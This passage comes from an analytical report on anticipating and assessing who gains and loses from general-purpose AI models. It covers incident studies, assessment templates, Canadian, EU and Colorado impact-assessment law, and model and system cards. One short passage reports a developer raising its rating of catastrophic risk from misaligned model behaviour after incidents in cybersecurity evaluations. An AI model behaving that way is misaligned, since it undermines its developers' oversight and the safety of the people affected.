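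Tang and colleagues built a tool, RiskLens, that looks for warnings in the past. They collected 10,443 AI products and 2,034 incidents, and had a language model describe each by eight features, such as its application domain and target users. RiskLens then scores how relevant each incident is to a new product:

score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + β₉s + b)

Here *mᵢ* is 1 if the product and the incident match on feature *i* and 0 otherwise, and *s* measures how similar their descriptions are. The weights β and the constant *b* come from training, and σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The tool shows the user the five incidents with the highest scores, along with a story about how something similar might happen to the new product.

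The tool's features are hard to apply to a general-purpose model. The tool's language model must choose exactly one of 32 application domains and one of 30 target user groups. A general-purpose model could serve most of the 960 combinations, so a single choice would hide nearly all of its uses. The original features also left out vulnerable groups, which Tang and colleagues added, along with 12 other features, after a study in which 21 people used the tool.

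In the evaluation, a language model preferred RiskLens's recommendations to those of a simpler method in 86.2% of comparisons, but this doesn't show whether RiskLens can predict harm. The tool had also learned what counts as relevant from a language model's ratings of 50,000 pairs of products and incidents. A better test would check whether the products later caused incidents like the ones RiskLens had recommended as relevant.

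### Do the anticipated harms occur?

It would be useful to test every method the same way, by comparing a list of uses or harms drawn up before a model's release with what happened afterward. No published study appears to have done this for a general-purpose model, though one may exist.

The nearest substitute is *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025). The study classified 499 incidents from two public databases by hand, starting from a merged version of two earlier taxonomies. It identified 41 harms, of which only one, "overburdening ecosystems", was missing from the literature reviewed. For example, several magazines received so many poor AI-written submissions that they closed their online submission portals.

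This comparison favours taxonomies because coders who start from a list of categories will tend to find those categories. The lists also didn't rely on foresight alone. One had been tried out on reported incidents, and Li and colleagues took their privacy harms from a study of 321 incidents. The result still suggests that the broad kinds of harm are fairly well known.

Li and colleagues also classified the causes of each incident, and their results support the same conclusion. They found only six incidents in which a developer had failed to anticipate a plausible use. That count is rough because outsiders can't easily tell what a developer anticipated. Malicious use contributed to 198 incidents, many of them involving deepfakes, which are fabricated images or recordings of real people. Deepfakes were hardly a surprise, since Diakopoulos and a colleague had used scenario writing to explore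 how they might affect the 2020 American presidential election.

The incidents don't show how common each harm is. Newspapers are more likely to report a sensational deepfake than an employee's secret use of a chatbot. The databases record single events, so they largely miss harms that build up slowly, such as the loss of critical thinking. When a report didn't make clear whether anyone was harmed, Li and colleagues assumed the worst case.

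Most of the incidents in the study harmed people or organisations that were not using the AI system, such as a person whose face appears in fake pornography. An earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds found that the vast majority harmed the system's users. Li and colleagues think that generative AI does harm differently. If they are right, a developer that relied on the older pattern would have identified the right kinds of harm but expected them to fall mainly on users.

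### The same chatbot with and without a use

Assessment templates use a series of questions that are supposed to help a team think of harms and affected people. In *Assessing AI Impact Assessments*, Johnson and Heidari (2023) tested whether this works when a system's use is open-ended. Their participants were 38 students on a university AI ethics course. In one 80-minute online class, teams of three or four played the roles of machine learning scientist, product manager and user representative. Each team filled in one of three templates, from Canada's Treasury Board, the US government's Chief Information Officers Council, or Microsoft.

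All the teams assessed an imaginary AI model that could hold realistic video conversations. Half assessed it as a general-purpose product whose users could choose what kind of character to talk to. The others assessed it as a tool the company was using to conduct first interviews with job applicants. The underlying model had the same capabilities in both cases.

Students with the interview product chose fairness as the most urgent value more often, while those with the general-purpose product chose safety or human autonomy much more often. Both groups worried about accuracy, privacy and biased data. The students with the interview product also thought of applicants who might cheat or game the system with the right keywords. Those with the general-purpose product thought of deepfakes, violent content and people who trust false information.

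For a distributional assessment, the drop in attention to fairness is the most important difference. A conversation with a character of one's choice might serve some groups worse than others, but this is harder to imagine than unfairness in a job interview, where applicants can be compared and somebody gets the job.

The templates also fitted the general-purpose product less well. With all three, students who assessed it reported that some parts didn't seem to apply. They reported this most often with the Canadian template, which has a section on the system's intended use. One student said it seemed to be meant for somebody who both creates a model and applies it in a particular field. Others had to invent uses before they could answer, or pick one option where several were possible.

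Filling in a template changed what the students thought about. Afterwards, half of them chose a different value as the most urgent, and their average level of concern about generative AI rose from 4.00 to 4.32 out of 5. Several mentioned effects on people who don't use the product, such as job losses, which nobody had listed before. But the new concerns often came from the template itself. Only the US government's template asked about children, and several students who used it then worried about children. One student complained that the Canadian template didn't ask which groups the system might harm disproportionately.

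Johnson and Heidari ran no significance tests, and their students had no real product and no hiring experience. The study therefore can't show how large these effects would be in a company. The trouble with questions about intended use is easier to generalise, because a professional team whose model had no intended use would have to answer the same questions.

### What companies report

*AI Governance Behind the Scenes* (Berrick, 2024), a report from the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, draws on a workshop, meetings and interviews with more than 60 companies. Most of these companies consider unintended as well as intended uses in their assessments, but many also find it hard to anticipate all the risks, partly because general-purpose models have so many uses.

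A common definition of risk is the likelihood of a harm multiplied by its severity. Companies may be able to judge how severe a harmful use would be, but not how likely it is, especially since the users and their habits can change after release. Without a likelihood, they can't calculate the risk or compare it with other risks.

Many companies that build on another firm's model have trouble getting answers from its developer about possible uses and known risks. Some developers keep the information secret for commercial reasons, and others don't have it or send a salesperson who can't explain it.

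To save work, some companies use one assessment for several "comparable" uses, but Berrick found no clear rule for deciding which uses are comparable. A software company may see screening applicants for nursing jobs and for warehouse jobs as the same use, although the applicants, and the groups among them that lose, can be very different.

Berrick's report gives no counts for words like "many" and "most", and it doesn't separate developers from deployers. It shows that companies use these assessments to protect themselves. For example, a firm with valuable trade secrets may focus on the risk of losing them. So a long list of anticipated risks may contain little about who else will gain or lose.

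### Who can speak for people affected by an unknown use?

Kieslich and colleagues want lay people to take part in assessments because experts have their own blind spots and developers tend to be too optimistic about the systems they build. They also argue on democratic grounds that the public should have a say in how society uses a powerful technology.

The right people to consult are hard to find, because even those whom a future product will reject don't yet know it will affect them. A panel of the model's users is a poor substitute if most of the harm falls on people who don't use it, as it did in the incidents that Li and colleagues examined.

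The scenario studies show that a panel can easily leave people out. In the news study, 106 of the 119 writers were White and 84 had at least a bachelor's degree. The chatbot study reached only fluent English speakers who belonged to an online survey panel, which excluded many people with weak digital skills. According to Kieslich and colleagues, earlier surveys found that the groups most exposed to harm from AI, such as people with low incomes, are also the least likely to engage with the subject.

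A developer also cannot safely guess what an absent group would say. In the chatbot study, White participants described harms in 30 of 51 stories, and the other participants in 24 of 55. This surprised the researchers, given the extensive earlier evidence that AI discriminates against people of colour. The sample was too small to be conclusive, but the result is a good reason to ask people instead of assuming their views.

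Even a representative panel may have no influence. The people who wrote scenarios had no power over any developer, and the students in the classroom had no product to change, so these studies can't show whether consultation alters a release. Berrick found that when risk managers warn that a use is very risky, their superiors may tell them to focus on managing the risk instead. A company that treats its own staff this way will probably not drop a product because an outside panel objects, unless a regulator or some other forum can make it answer the objections.

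Defenders of broad panels can reply that people don't need to know the exact use to set priorities and limits. Kieslich and colleagues say that scenarios can show "where to look first". In the news study, for example, some participants wanted to restrict generative AI to vetted users, or to keep it out of political and war reporting. Participants also assessed a rule the EU was then planning that would require labels on AI-generated content. 29% of the content creators expected it to be ineffective, compared with 18% of the developers and 15% of the news consumers.

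This reply is right about part of the assessment. A panel can say how bad it would be to lose a job offer because of a machine's mistake, or insist that a person review every rejection. Such input helps with *v*, and a developer could write that requirement into its terms of use before release. But the panel can't supply *n*, and a ban on AI in war reporting protects people only from a use that somebody has already imagined. Some limits will also conflict with other rights. Kieslich and colleagues note that a total ban on generative AI could violate freedom of expression.

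A broad panel can also help a developer find more people to consult. After one participant in the chatbot study described AI as a threat to religion and another praised chatbots as helpful to people with ADHD, the researchers suggested workshops with faith groups and patients. A developer could hold such workshops before release, but it would still miss groups that nobody on the panel had thought of.

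## Impact assessment laws that apply when a system is put to use

Several governments have dealt with unknown uses by delaying the assessment until a system has a particular use. Their laws require it from the organisation that puts the system to that use. An employer that wants software to rank job applicants knows what the software will do, roughly how many people will apply and what groups they are likely to belong to. In the formula, the employer can count *n* and estimate *v* for its own use.

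Knowing how a system will be used also shortens the assessment. One expert interviewed for *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), uses a questionnaire covering 50 rights. The expert's organisation first asks what a system does and in what context, then leaves out irrelevant rights, whereas an assessor of a general-purpose model could leave out hardly any.

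Suppose an employer buys a chat assistant to help staff write emails faster, and a recruiter starts using it to rank job applicants by their CVs. The model hasn't changed, but it now affects people who have never used it. Whether anyone has to assess the new use depends on the country, the kind of employer and how the seller describes the assistant.

### Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make or support an administrative decision, one that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the questionnaire now has 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, up from 48 and 33 in the earlier count.

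| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultation | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

If *R* is the number of risk points and *M* the number of mitigation points, the final score is

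S = R if M is below 80% of 77, and S = 0.85 × R otherwise.

The score as a percentage of 169 determines the impact level. Level I goes up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV covers anything higher. A department with 90 risk points scores 53%, which is Level III. If it also has 62 mitigation points, its score drops to 76.5, or 45%, and it moves to Level II. With 61 or fewer, it stays at Level III.

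The level determines how much checking the project needs. Projects at Levels II to IV must undergo peer review, and Levels II and III require at least one expert reviewer, according to a guide by the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025). Human involvement in decisions also increases with the level. In the original 2019 rules, a system at Level I or II could decide without direct human involvement, while at Levels III and IV a person had to make the final decision. Under those rules, the 62nd mitigation point in the example would have removed the requirement for a person to make the final decision.

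The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to fill in an impact assessment questionnaire at the start of a system's design phase and again before the system goes live. They must publish the final result and update it when the system's function or scope changes. Some duties apply at every impact level, such as consulting lawyers, monitoring outcomes and giving people a way to challenge a decision.

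The questionnaire covers some distributional matters, including whether a project serves disadvantaged groups, how it affects people with disabilities, and how well the system works for people with different combinations of personal characteristics. It also asks about expected benefits. But the answers go into one score for the whole project, so a system that seriously harms one group can get the same score as one that slightly harms everybody. An outsider may be able to distinguish the two from the published answers, but not from the level alone.

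The rule for unanswerable questions is a bigger problem for general-purpose models. Officials who don't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets little or no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on risk questions, a department that knows little about a purchased model gets fewer points than one that knows the model is risky, so it may be placed at a lower level with fewer duties.

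In Canada, whether a general-purpose tool needs an assessment depends on the task. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive covers a chatbot that officers use to recommend a course of action, a tool that screens CVs, and a summary of a client's information that helps an officer decide on eligibility. It doesn't cover brainstorming, drafting documents or summarising an unclassified news article for colleagues, even if the same assistant does both kinds of task. A department must still assess a covered use if an officer makes the final decision, and it must treat an existing system as new if it starts using the system for a different service.

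If the recruiter works for a federal department, ranking applicants with the assistant requires an assessment. This requirement may go unnoticed, because the procedure starts with the design phase of a project, and a recruiter who pastes CVs into a program already on the computer may not think of it as a project. The directive covers about 97 federal institutions and no private employers.

### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

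The AI Act lists eight areas in which certain uses of AI are high-risk, among them education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services. Article 27 requires some deployers of high-risk systems to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use them. It applies to public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, except when they use AI in critical infrastructure. It also applies to organisations that use AI to score people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

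An ordinary private employer that uses AI to rank job applicants is therefore exempt, even though this use is on the high-risk list. A city council that uses AI in the same way must carry out the assessment. The right-hand column below gives invented answers for such a council.

| Required element | Example |
|---|---|
| The process in which the deployer uses the system | The assistant ranks CVs and a recruiter reads the top 20 |
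| Period and frequency of use | One year, about 50 vacancies |
| People and groups likely to be affected | 2,000 applicants, including recent immigrants |
| Specific risks of harm | Low ranks for people with foreign qualifications |
| Human oversight | A trained recruiter also reads a sample of low-ranked CVs |
| Measures if the harm occurs | A complaints procedure and a new ranking by hand |

The second and third elements help the council estimate *n*, and the fourth concerns *v*. But Article 27 only requires the council to describe harms. The council doesn't have to count benefits, compare the assistant with its human recruiters, or quantify anything, so it could comply without finding out which group does better under the new procedure.

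The deployer must report the results to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, using a template that the EU's AI Office was still developing with FRA's help in December 2025. Deployers may reuse earlier assessments, including the provider's, and must update their own assessment when one of its elements changes. A summary goes into a public EU database, except in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control. The authority could become the "forum" that accountability requires, but deployers only have to notify it, not get its approval, and FRA points out that they can carry out the assessment on their own.

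These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) identifies as Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That may help deployers answer distributional questions, because comparing results by ethnicity requires knowing or estimating people's ethnicity.

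*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that Article 27 sets a minimum for public bodies and that national authorities may demand a stricter assessment.

### A method that refuses to average

Article 27 doesn't specify how to judge whether a risk is large. Mantelero (2024), in *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act*, proposed the main elements of a template. In May 2026 he completed a method for the European Commission's research directorate, intended for people applying for EU research funding. Rijo (2026) describes the method in *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing*. The assessor rates the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high, depending on how likely the harm is, how many people it could reach, how severe it would be and how hard it would be to repair. The levels have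 no numerical values, and the assessor does not average them across rights.

Suppose the city council rates the risk to non-discrimination as very high, and the risks to data protection and to the right to an effective remedy as low. If the levels were scored from 1 (low) to 4 (very high), the average would be (4 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 2, or medium, and a reader who saw only the average would miss the very high risk of discrimination. Averaging also treats the step from low to medium as equal to the step from high to very high, which nobody has shown to be true.

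However, nobody can calculate a distributional total without numbers. The formula adds gains and losses in a common unit, which Mantelero's method deliberately lacks. If one version of the assistant discriminates less but exposes more personal data, the ratings show the conflict but not which version is better overall. They also can't show whether a group's gains from tutoring outweigh its losses from screening. Defenders of the method can reply that having no total is an advantage, because totals hide individual losses.

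An assessor could still make a limited comparison between groups X and Y by rating every right separately for each. If Y's rating is at least as bad as X's for every right, and worse for at least one, Y faces the greater risk however the rights are weighted. If X does worse on privacy and Y on equality, somebody has to decide which matters more. This may happen often, but the assessor would at least know when the result depends on that choice.

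The ratings are also hard to combine across deployers, because each depends partly on how many people are at risk. A village council with 20 applicants may rate a risk as low when a large city using the same assistant rates it as high. A hundred low ratings therefore don't establish the overall level of risk.

Mantelero's note is not official EU guidance. According to Rijo, its web sources date from the first half of 2024, and it doesn't mention the 2026 amendment. It argues that when organisations consider other rights as part of a data protection assessment, they tend to justify their decisions in data protection terms, which hides their reasoning about those rights.

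### When a chat assistant becomes high-risk

Article 27 applies only if the system is high-risk, and whether it is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. The provider, here the company that sells the assistant, defines this purpose in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. A company that sells a general assistant may not state a specific purpose.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, would classify a system as high-risk if a company presents it as broadly useful and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. The Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, especially if they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Almost any chat assistant can rank CVs, which is a high-risk use, so a company that advertises its assistant for all kinds of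 office work would probably be selling a high-risk system.

The provider of a high-risk system must identify the system's known and reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, examine the training data for bias, and give deployers information that includes, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups. The provider therefore has to anticipate uses, but it can work from the Act's list of high-risk uses rather than imagining every possible use.

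The company can avoid these duties by excluding high-risk uses, but a sentence in the terms of service won't be enough if its advertisements show a recruiter using the system to rank applicants. The Commission wants limits that are clear, concrete and coherent across all materials.

If the company properly excludes recruitment, the responsibility can move to the employer. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The employer in the example bought a writing aid, but may have become the provider of a high-risk recruitment system by using it to rank applicants. The employer would then have to manage the system's risks throughout its life, prepare technical documentation and deal with possible bias in training data it has never seen.

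Article 25 generally requires the original provider to give the new one information. But it waives the duty to hand over documentation if the original provider clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. The exclusion that makes the employer responsible can therefore also leave it without the documents it needs. A cautious employer would stop ranking applicants this way, which may be what the legislators wanted, but one that doesn't know the rule will probably continue.

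Employers can't use the Act's exceptions for narrow procedural or preparatory tasks if the system profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things about them, such as their behaviour or health. Ranking people by their CVs is very likely to count as profiling, even if a recruiter makes the final choice. Asking the assistant to draft interview questions for a vacancy is unlikely to count.

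It is less clear whether a single recruiter's habit amounts to a change of intended purpose by the employer. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. Its classification guidelines were due by 2 February 2026, but it had apparently not adopted a final version by early December. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

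### Colorado replaces assessments with notices

Colorado passed a law in 2024 that required annual impact assessments for high-risk AI systems and reasonable care from their developers and deployers. Legislators replaced it before it took effect, and the new law drops both requirements, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. The governor signed the new law on 14 May 2026. It applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

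The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, education, housing, credit, insurance, health care and essential public services. A deployer must tell people that it uses such a system. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in it. That person can then ask to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision, to the extent "commercially reasonable".

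The law exempts chat tools if nobody markets, configures or intends them for such decisions and an acceptable use policy forbids that use. An employer that uses its assistant to rank applicants probably loses the exemption, because it now intends the tool for a hiring decision. It would then have to notify the applicants. The developer would not have to tell the employer about the system's limits, because that duty covers only uses for which the developer marketed, configured, sold or licensed the system. The developer also would not be liable under this law for discrimination resulting from a use it never intended.

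These rights may help an applicant who was rejected because of a mistake in her file, but they are less useful for finding out whether her group does worse. She can't learn from a letter about one decision that the system wrongly rejects Y's applicants 50% more often than X's, and the law doesn't require the employer to count its results by group.

The three laws also disagree about modest uses of the same assistant.

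| Use of the assistant | Canada, federal department | EU | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking job applicants | Assessment | High-risk, but only some deployers must assess | Notice and review, no assessment |
| Summarising a benefits file for the official who decides | Assessment | Disputed | Largely exempt if it produces no score or influential inference |
| Drafting a routine letter | No assessment | Not high-risk | Exempt |

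An official who reads only an assistant's summary won't see what the assistant left out. Canada's rules account for this risk better than Colorado's. In the EU, two people developing transcription and summary tools for benefits offices told FRA they thought their system would be high-risk because it contributes to decisions. Others with supporting systems thought theirs would be exempt.

### How well do organisations assess rights?

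Nobody can yet measure compliance with Article 27, because it doesn't apply until December 2027. The closest evidence is 38 interviews that FRA conducted with providers, deployers and experts between summer 2024 and early 2025. They covered AI used for asylum, education, employment, policing and public benefits in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden.

None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. They concentrated on data protection, technical performance and business risks, and some also looked for discrimination. None of those working in employment mentioned the right to choose an occupation and engage in work, and none of those in education mentioned the right to education. One provider had no internal guidelines on fundamental rights because its customers had shown too little interest.

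Many were unsure whether their systems were high-risk, and people discussing the same system sometimes disagreed. One thought a system couldn't be high-risk because it processed no personal data, and another because safeguards had already removed the risks, but neither reason comes from the Act's definition. FRA also cites a 2023 review in which appliedAI, a German organisation, couldn't clearly classify 40% of more than 100 business AI systems. That review came before the exceptions for minor tasks, which add another point that companies can dispute.

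Checking for bias doesn't always lead to changes. One employer checked its system for gender and age bias, and a respondent there said this had raised awareness but had not led to new processes or policies.

A case from education is more encouraging. The deployer of a system that assesses children's reading realised that the system might underrate pupils who speak another language at home, because they may not know certain words or references. The deployer asked the provider to adjust the texts and to let teachers record which pupils were learning the language as a second one. Assessment at the point of use can find this kind of problem, which a general test of the model by language might have missed because the problem depended on the texts and the pupils.

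The 38 interviewees can't represent all organisations in five countries. The interviews also took place before the duties applied and before a template existed, so the results may be too pessimistic about what organisations will do once the duties apply. But the interviewees also lacked knowledge, which a new deadline won't provide. In an interview with APDCAT, the Catalan data protection authority, Mantelero said that very few experts can do these assessments. He considered data protection officers the most suitable people, provided they get the right training. Without it, they might well treat every problem as a matter of data protection, a habit his own note criticises.

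*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the civil society organisation ECNL, warns that deployers will be tempted to reduce the assessment to a checklist. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer organisation CECU, criticises Article 27's limited scope and minimal procedural safeguards. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) concludes that self-assessment works only alongside independent oversight by bodies with enough money and expertise.

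Canada has more experience. In *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, Kaye (2024) reports that several federal agencies, including the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, have assessed systems under the scheme, and that its managers call it a work in progress. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's consultation draft, *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, lists scope, peer review and the timing of publication among the challenges. Departments may complete assessments without reducing the number of people harmed.

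### Uses and effects that the laws miss

In most everyday uses of a chat assistant, no organisation is making a formal decision about anyone. When people ask for advice on an illness, a quarrel or a tenancy agreement, nobody has to assess the effects. Private uses like these were also the most common subject of the chatbot stories that Kieslich and colleagues collected.

These laws also largely leave out tutoring. The EU's high-risk list covers AI that decides school admissions, evaluates learning outcomes or determines what level of education someone should get. It doesn't cover an assistant that only explains fractions, and Colorado exempts routine "classroom personalization". If group Y loses through screening but gains more through tutoring, as in the earlier example, Article 27 assessments might record the loss and miss the gain, even if every deployer complied. They would also miss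 a loss if the tutor explained things badly in Y's language.

Deployers that must carry out an assessment may know little about the model. Berrick found that companies often struggle to get answers from developers, and a small council has less bargaining power than most companies. EU law separately requires developers of general-purpose models to give information about those models to firms that build on them, but this doesn't cover the recruiter's employer, which only bought a finished assistant.

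Harm can also be spread too thinly for any single deployer to notice. Suppose an employer has 20 applicants from group X and 20 from group Y, and the model wrongly rejects 10% of X and 15% of Y. The employer can expect two wrongful rejections in X and three in Y, a difference that could easily be chance. Across 500 such employers, the expected totals are 1,000 and 1,500. ENNHRI (2025), a network of European human rights institutions, recommends that assessments address collective and societal harm, but each employer cannot see the other 499 employers' results.

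## Model cards and the developer's duties under EU law

Those 500 employers all use the same model, so its developer could test it once for all of them. An employer testing alone would need about 690 applicants from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates of 10% and 15% at the usual 5% significance level. A developer can generate that many test CVs with its own model and publish the results on the day of release.

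Such results usually go in a model card, a short document published with a model that states its intended uses, test results and limits. EU law requires developers to give information to the firms that build on their models, and to assess the large-scale risks of the most capable models.

### The original model card

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed a record of one or two pages with nine sections. Companies often released models whose bias was then discovered by users, and the record was meant to prevent this. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionately many errors on darker-skinned women.

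The most important part of the card is the results broken down by single characteristics and by combinations of them. A 1976 lawsuit against General Motors shows why the combinations matter. The judges noted that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people as factory workers, and concluded that it could not have discriminated against Black women. But the secretaries were White and the factory workers were men. Hiring figures broken down only by gender or only by race would have looked acceptable, although a Black woman had no chance of a job.

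Mitchell and colleagues filled in a card for a model that detects smiles in photos. Its intended uses were fun applications, such as drawing cartoon smiles on faces, and aids for blind people. The card rules out using it to detect emotions, because the people who labelled the photos had judged only how the faces looked. Knowing the intended uses helped the researchers choose which errors to measure. The false discovery rate, the share of faces the model classified as smiling that were not, was much higher for older men than for other groups. The model also missed a larger share of real smiles among men overall than among women. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might be unsuitable for a diverse audience but useful for an app that finds fun moments in a photo collection.

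The card also lists gaps. It has no results by skin type, because the public photo collection had no skin-type labels, and it covers only two genders. A reader who wants to use the model on a different population therefore knows what to test first.

### What becomes of each field when the use is unknown

The model card design does not exclude general-purpose models. Mitchell and colleagues let developers define the intended use as broadly as they like, and accept "label images" as an answer. But they also write that developers need to examine the intended use and its context to choose the groups, and that the choice of error measures depends on the use too. A vague intended use therefore weakens most of the other fields. The right-hand column below shows what a developer can typically put in each field.

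| Field | Smile detector | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Type of network, version, date | The same, unless the developer keeps the design secret |
| Intended use | Fun photo apps and aids for blind people, not emotion detection | A wide range of tasks, minus those that the terms of use forbid |
| Factors | Gender and age | Any group, language or dialect |
| Metrics | Four error rates at one decision threshold | Different for each task, with no threshold until a deployer sets one |
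| Evaluation data | Photos of celebrities | Question sets that may resemble no actual deployment |
| Training data | Photos from the same collection | Enormous and often secret |
| Quantitative analyses | Errors by gender, by age and by both | Scores on many benchmarks, mostly averages |
| Ethical considerations | Photos of public figures only | Risks that depend on what deployers do |
| Caveats | No skin type, only two genders | Uses, groups and languages that nobody has tested |

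The field for ethical considerations comes closest to a distributional assessment. Mitchell and colleagues ask developers to use it to identify the potential recipients, likelihood and magnitude of harms. The recipients and likelihood would help estimate *n* in the formula from the first section, and the magnitude would help estimate *v*. But if developers can't determine these details, they need only note that they considered the harms and that the harms remain unknown. The developer of a general-purpose model could truthfully write that about most uses.

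The caveats field may become more valuable. A developer can't list every use it hasn't tested, but it can state the conditions of the tests it ran, such as the language of the CVs it used.

Developers have often neglected disaggregated results even for ordinary models. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of about 32,000 model cards, found that their evaluation sections tend to give figures for the test set as a whole. Many narrow models have an obvious use, so the difficulty of anticipating uses can't be the only reason.

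### System cards in 2026

Large developers now publish system cards, which cover a whole product, including its safeguards. This makes sense because products built on the same model can behave differently. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos share the same model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The company presents both as models for the hardest technical challenges, with examples including migrating old software and solving problems in black hole physics. These examples don't identify a particular population that a tester could compare by group.

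Much of the content of these cards deals with catastrophic risk. In its September 2026 card for the previous versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents involving models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

The cards also cover bias, but the word refers to several different things. One of Anthropic's system cards has a section on "bias and integrity" that covers political even-handedness, BBQ (the question set about stereotypes discussed earlier) and election integrity. Political even-handedness means treating opposing viewpoints with equal depth and quality. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) calls it "the lens through which we train and evaluate for bias in Claude". This matters to people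 who ask about politics, but an even-handed model can still give an applicant from group Y a low rank, whatever the applicant's political views. BBQ is more relevant to that applicant, though a good score on it may mainly reflect reasoning ability.

The same card's other sections, on child safety, suicide and self-harm, and disordered eating, are more useful to a distributional assessor than their titles suggest. Each covers a group of vulnerable people and a situation in which they might use the assistant, so the developer has in effect chosen a use and tested it.

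OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) appeared on 3 September. Six days later the company expanded its section on the limits of its alignment tests, adding that observing no failures does not prove the model is reliable across settings. The same caution would apply to any test for bias. In a separate safety overview, OpenAI reports that the model handles harmful requests better than its predecessor and applies age-appropriate limits more consistently for users under 18.

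These results mostly concern the assistant's users, not people such as job applicants whose CVs a recruiter pastes into it. An employer can't use Anthropic's three bias tests or OpenAI's findings on harmful requests to find out how often the model wrongly rejects applicants from each group. None of the three headings in Anthropic's section mentions hiring, lending or accuracy by language.

Baack (2026) argues that the benchmarks in system cards, press releases and company blogs are a curated subset of the developers' internal tests. A developer may therefore have run a test even if its result is missing, but the employer can't use a result that wasn't published.

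### What developers owe to product builders

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. It requires developers to prepare documentation for the authorities, to be provided on request, and for firms that build the model into their own systems. Annex XI lists the minimum contents of the documentation for the authorities, and Annex XII lists the minimum for these firms. Developers must also publish a summary of their training content.

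| Information | Product builders | Authorities, on request | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks and acceptable use policy | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| Type, origin and curation of training data | Yes | Yes, in more detail | Summary of content |
| Methods for detecting bias in the data | Not listed | Yes, where applicable | Not required |
| Results of the developer's evaluation | Not listed | Only for models with systemic risk | Not required |

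Annex XII, the list for product builders, omits the search for bias and the test results, the two items that matter most for a distributional assessment. Even the authorities' list includes the test results only for models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. A developer could comply with all of Annex XII and still leave a recruitment software firm to discover for itself that the model wrongly rejects 15% of Y's applicants.

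The firm has a reasonable argument for demanding more. Apart from the annex, Article 53 requires the developer to provide information that gives product builders a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enables them to comply with their own obligations under the Act. A known gap between groups is a limitation in the ordinary sense of the word. A firm that sells recruitment software would also find it hard to meet its own duties on bias without the developer's results. But the Act protects trade secrets. Article 53 also doesn't oblige the developer to test for group differences, so a developer that hasn't tested for them has no such limitation to report.

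Open models are partly exempt. A developer doesn't have to prepare either set of documentation if it releases a model under a free and open licence and publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), architecture and usage information. This exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk. Anyone building on an exempt model may have little documentation, but can run unlimited tests on it.

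The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers who sign and follow it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Its transparency chapter includes a standard documentation form. Signatories also promise to answer product builders' requests for further information, normally within 14 days, if the builders need it to understand the model or comply with the Act. This gives the recruitment software firm a practical way to ask about group differences. The employer that bought a finished assistant has no such right against the developer.

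### Where the Code places discrimination

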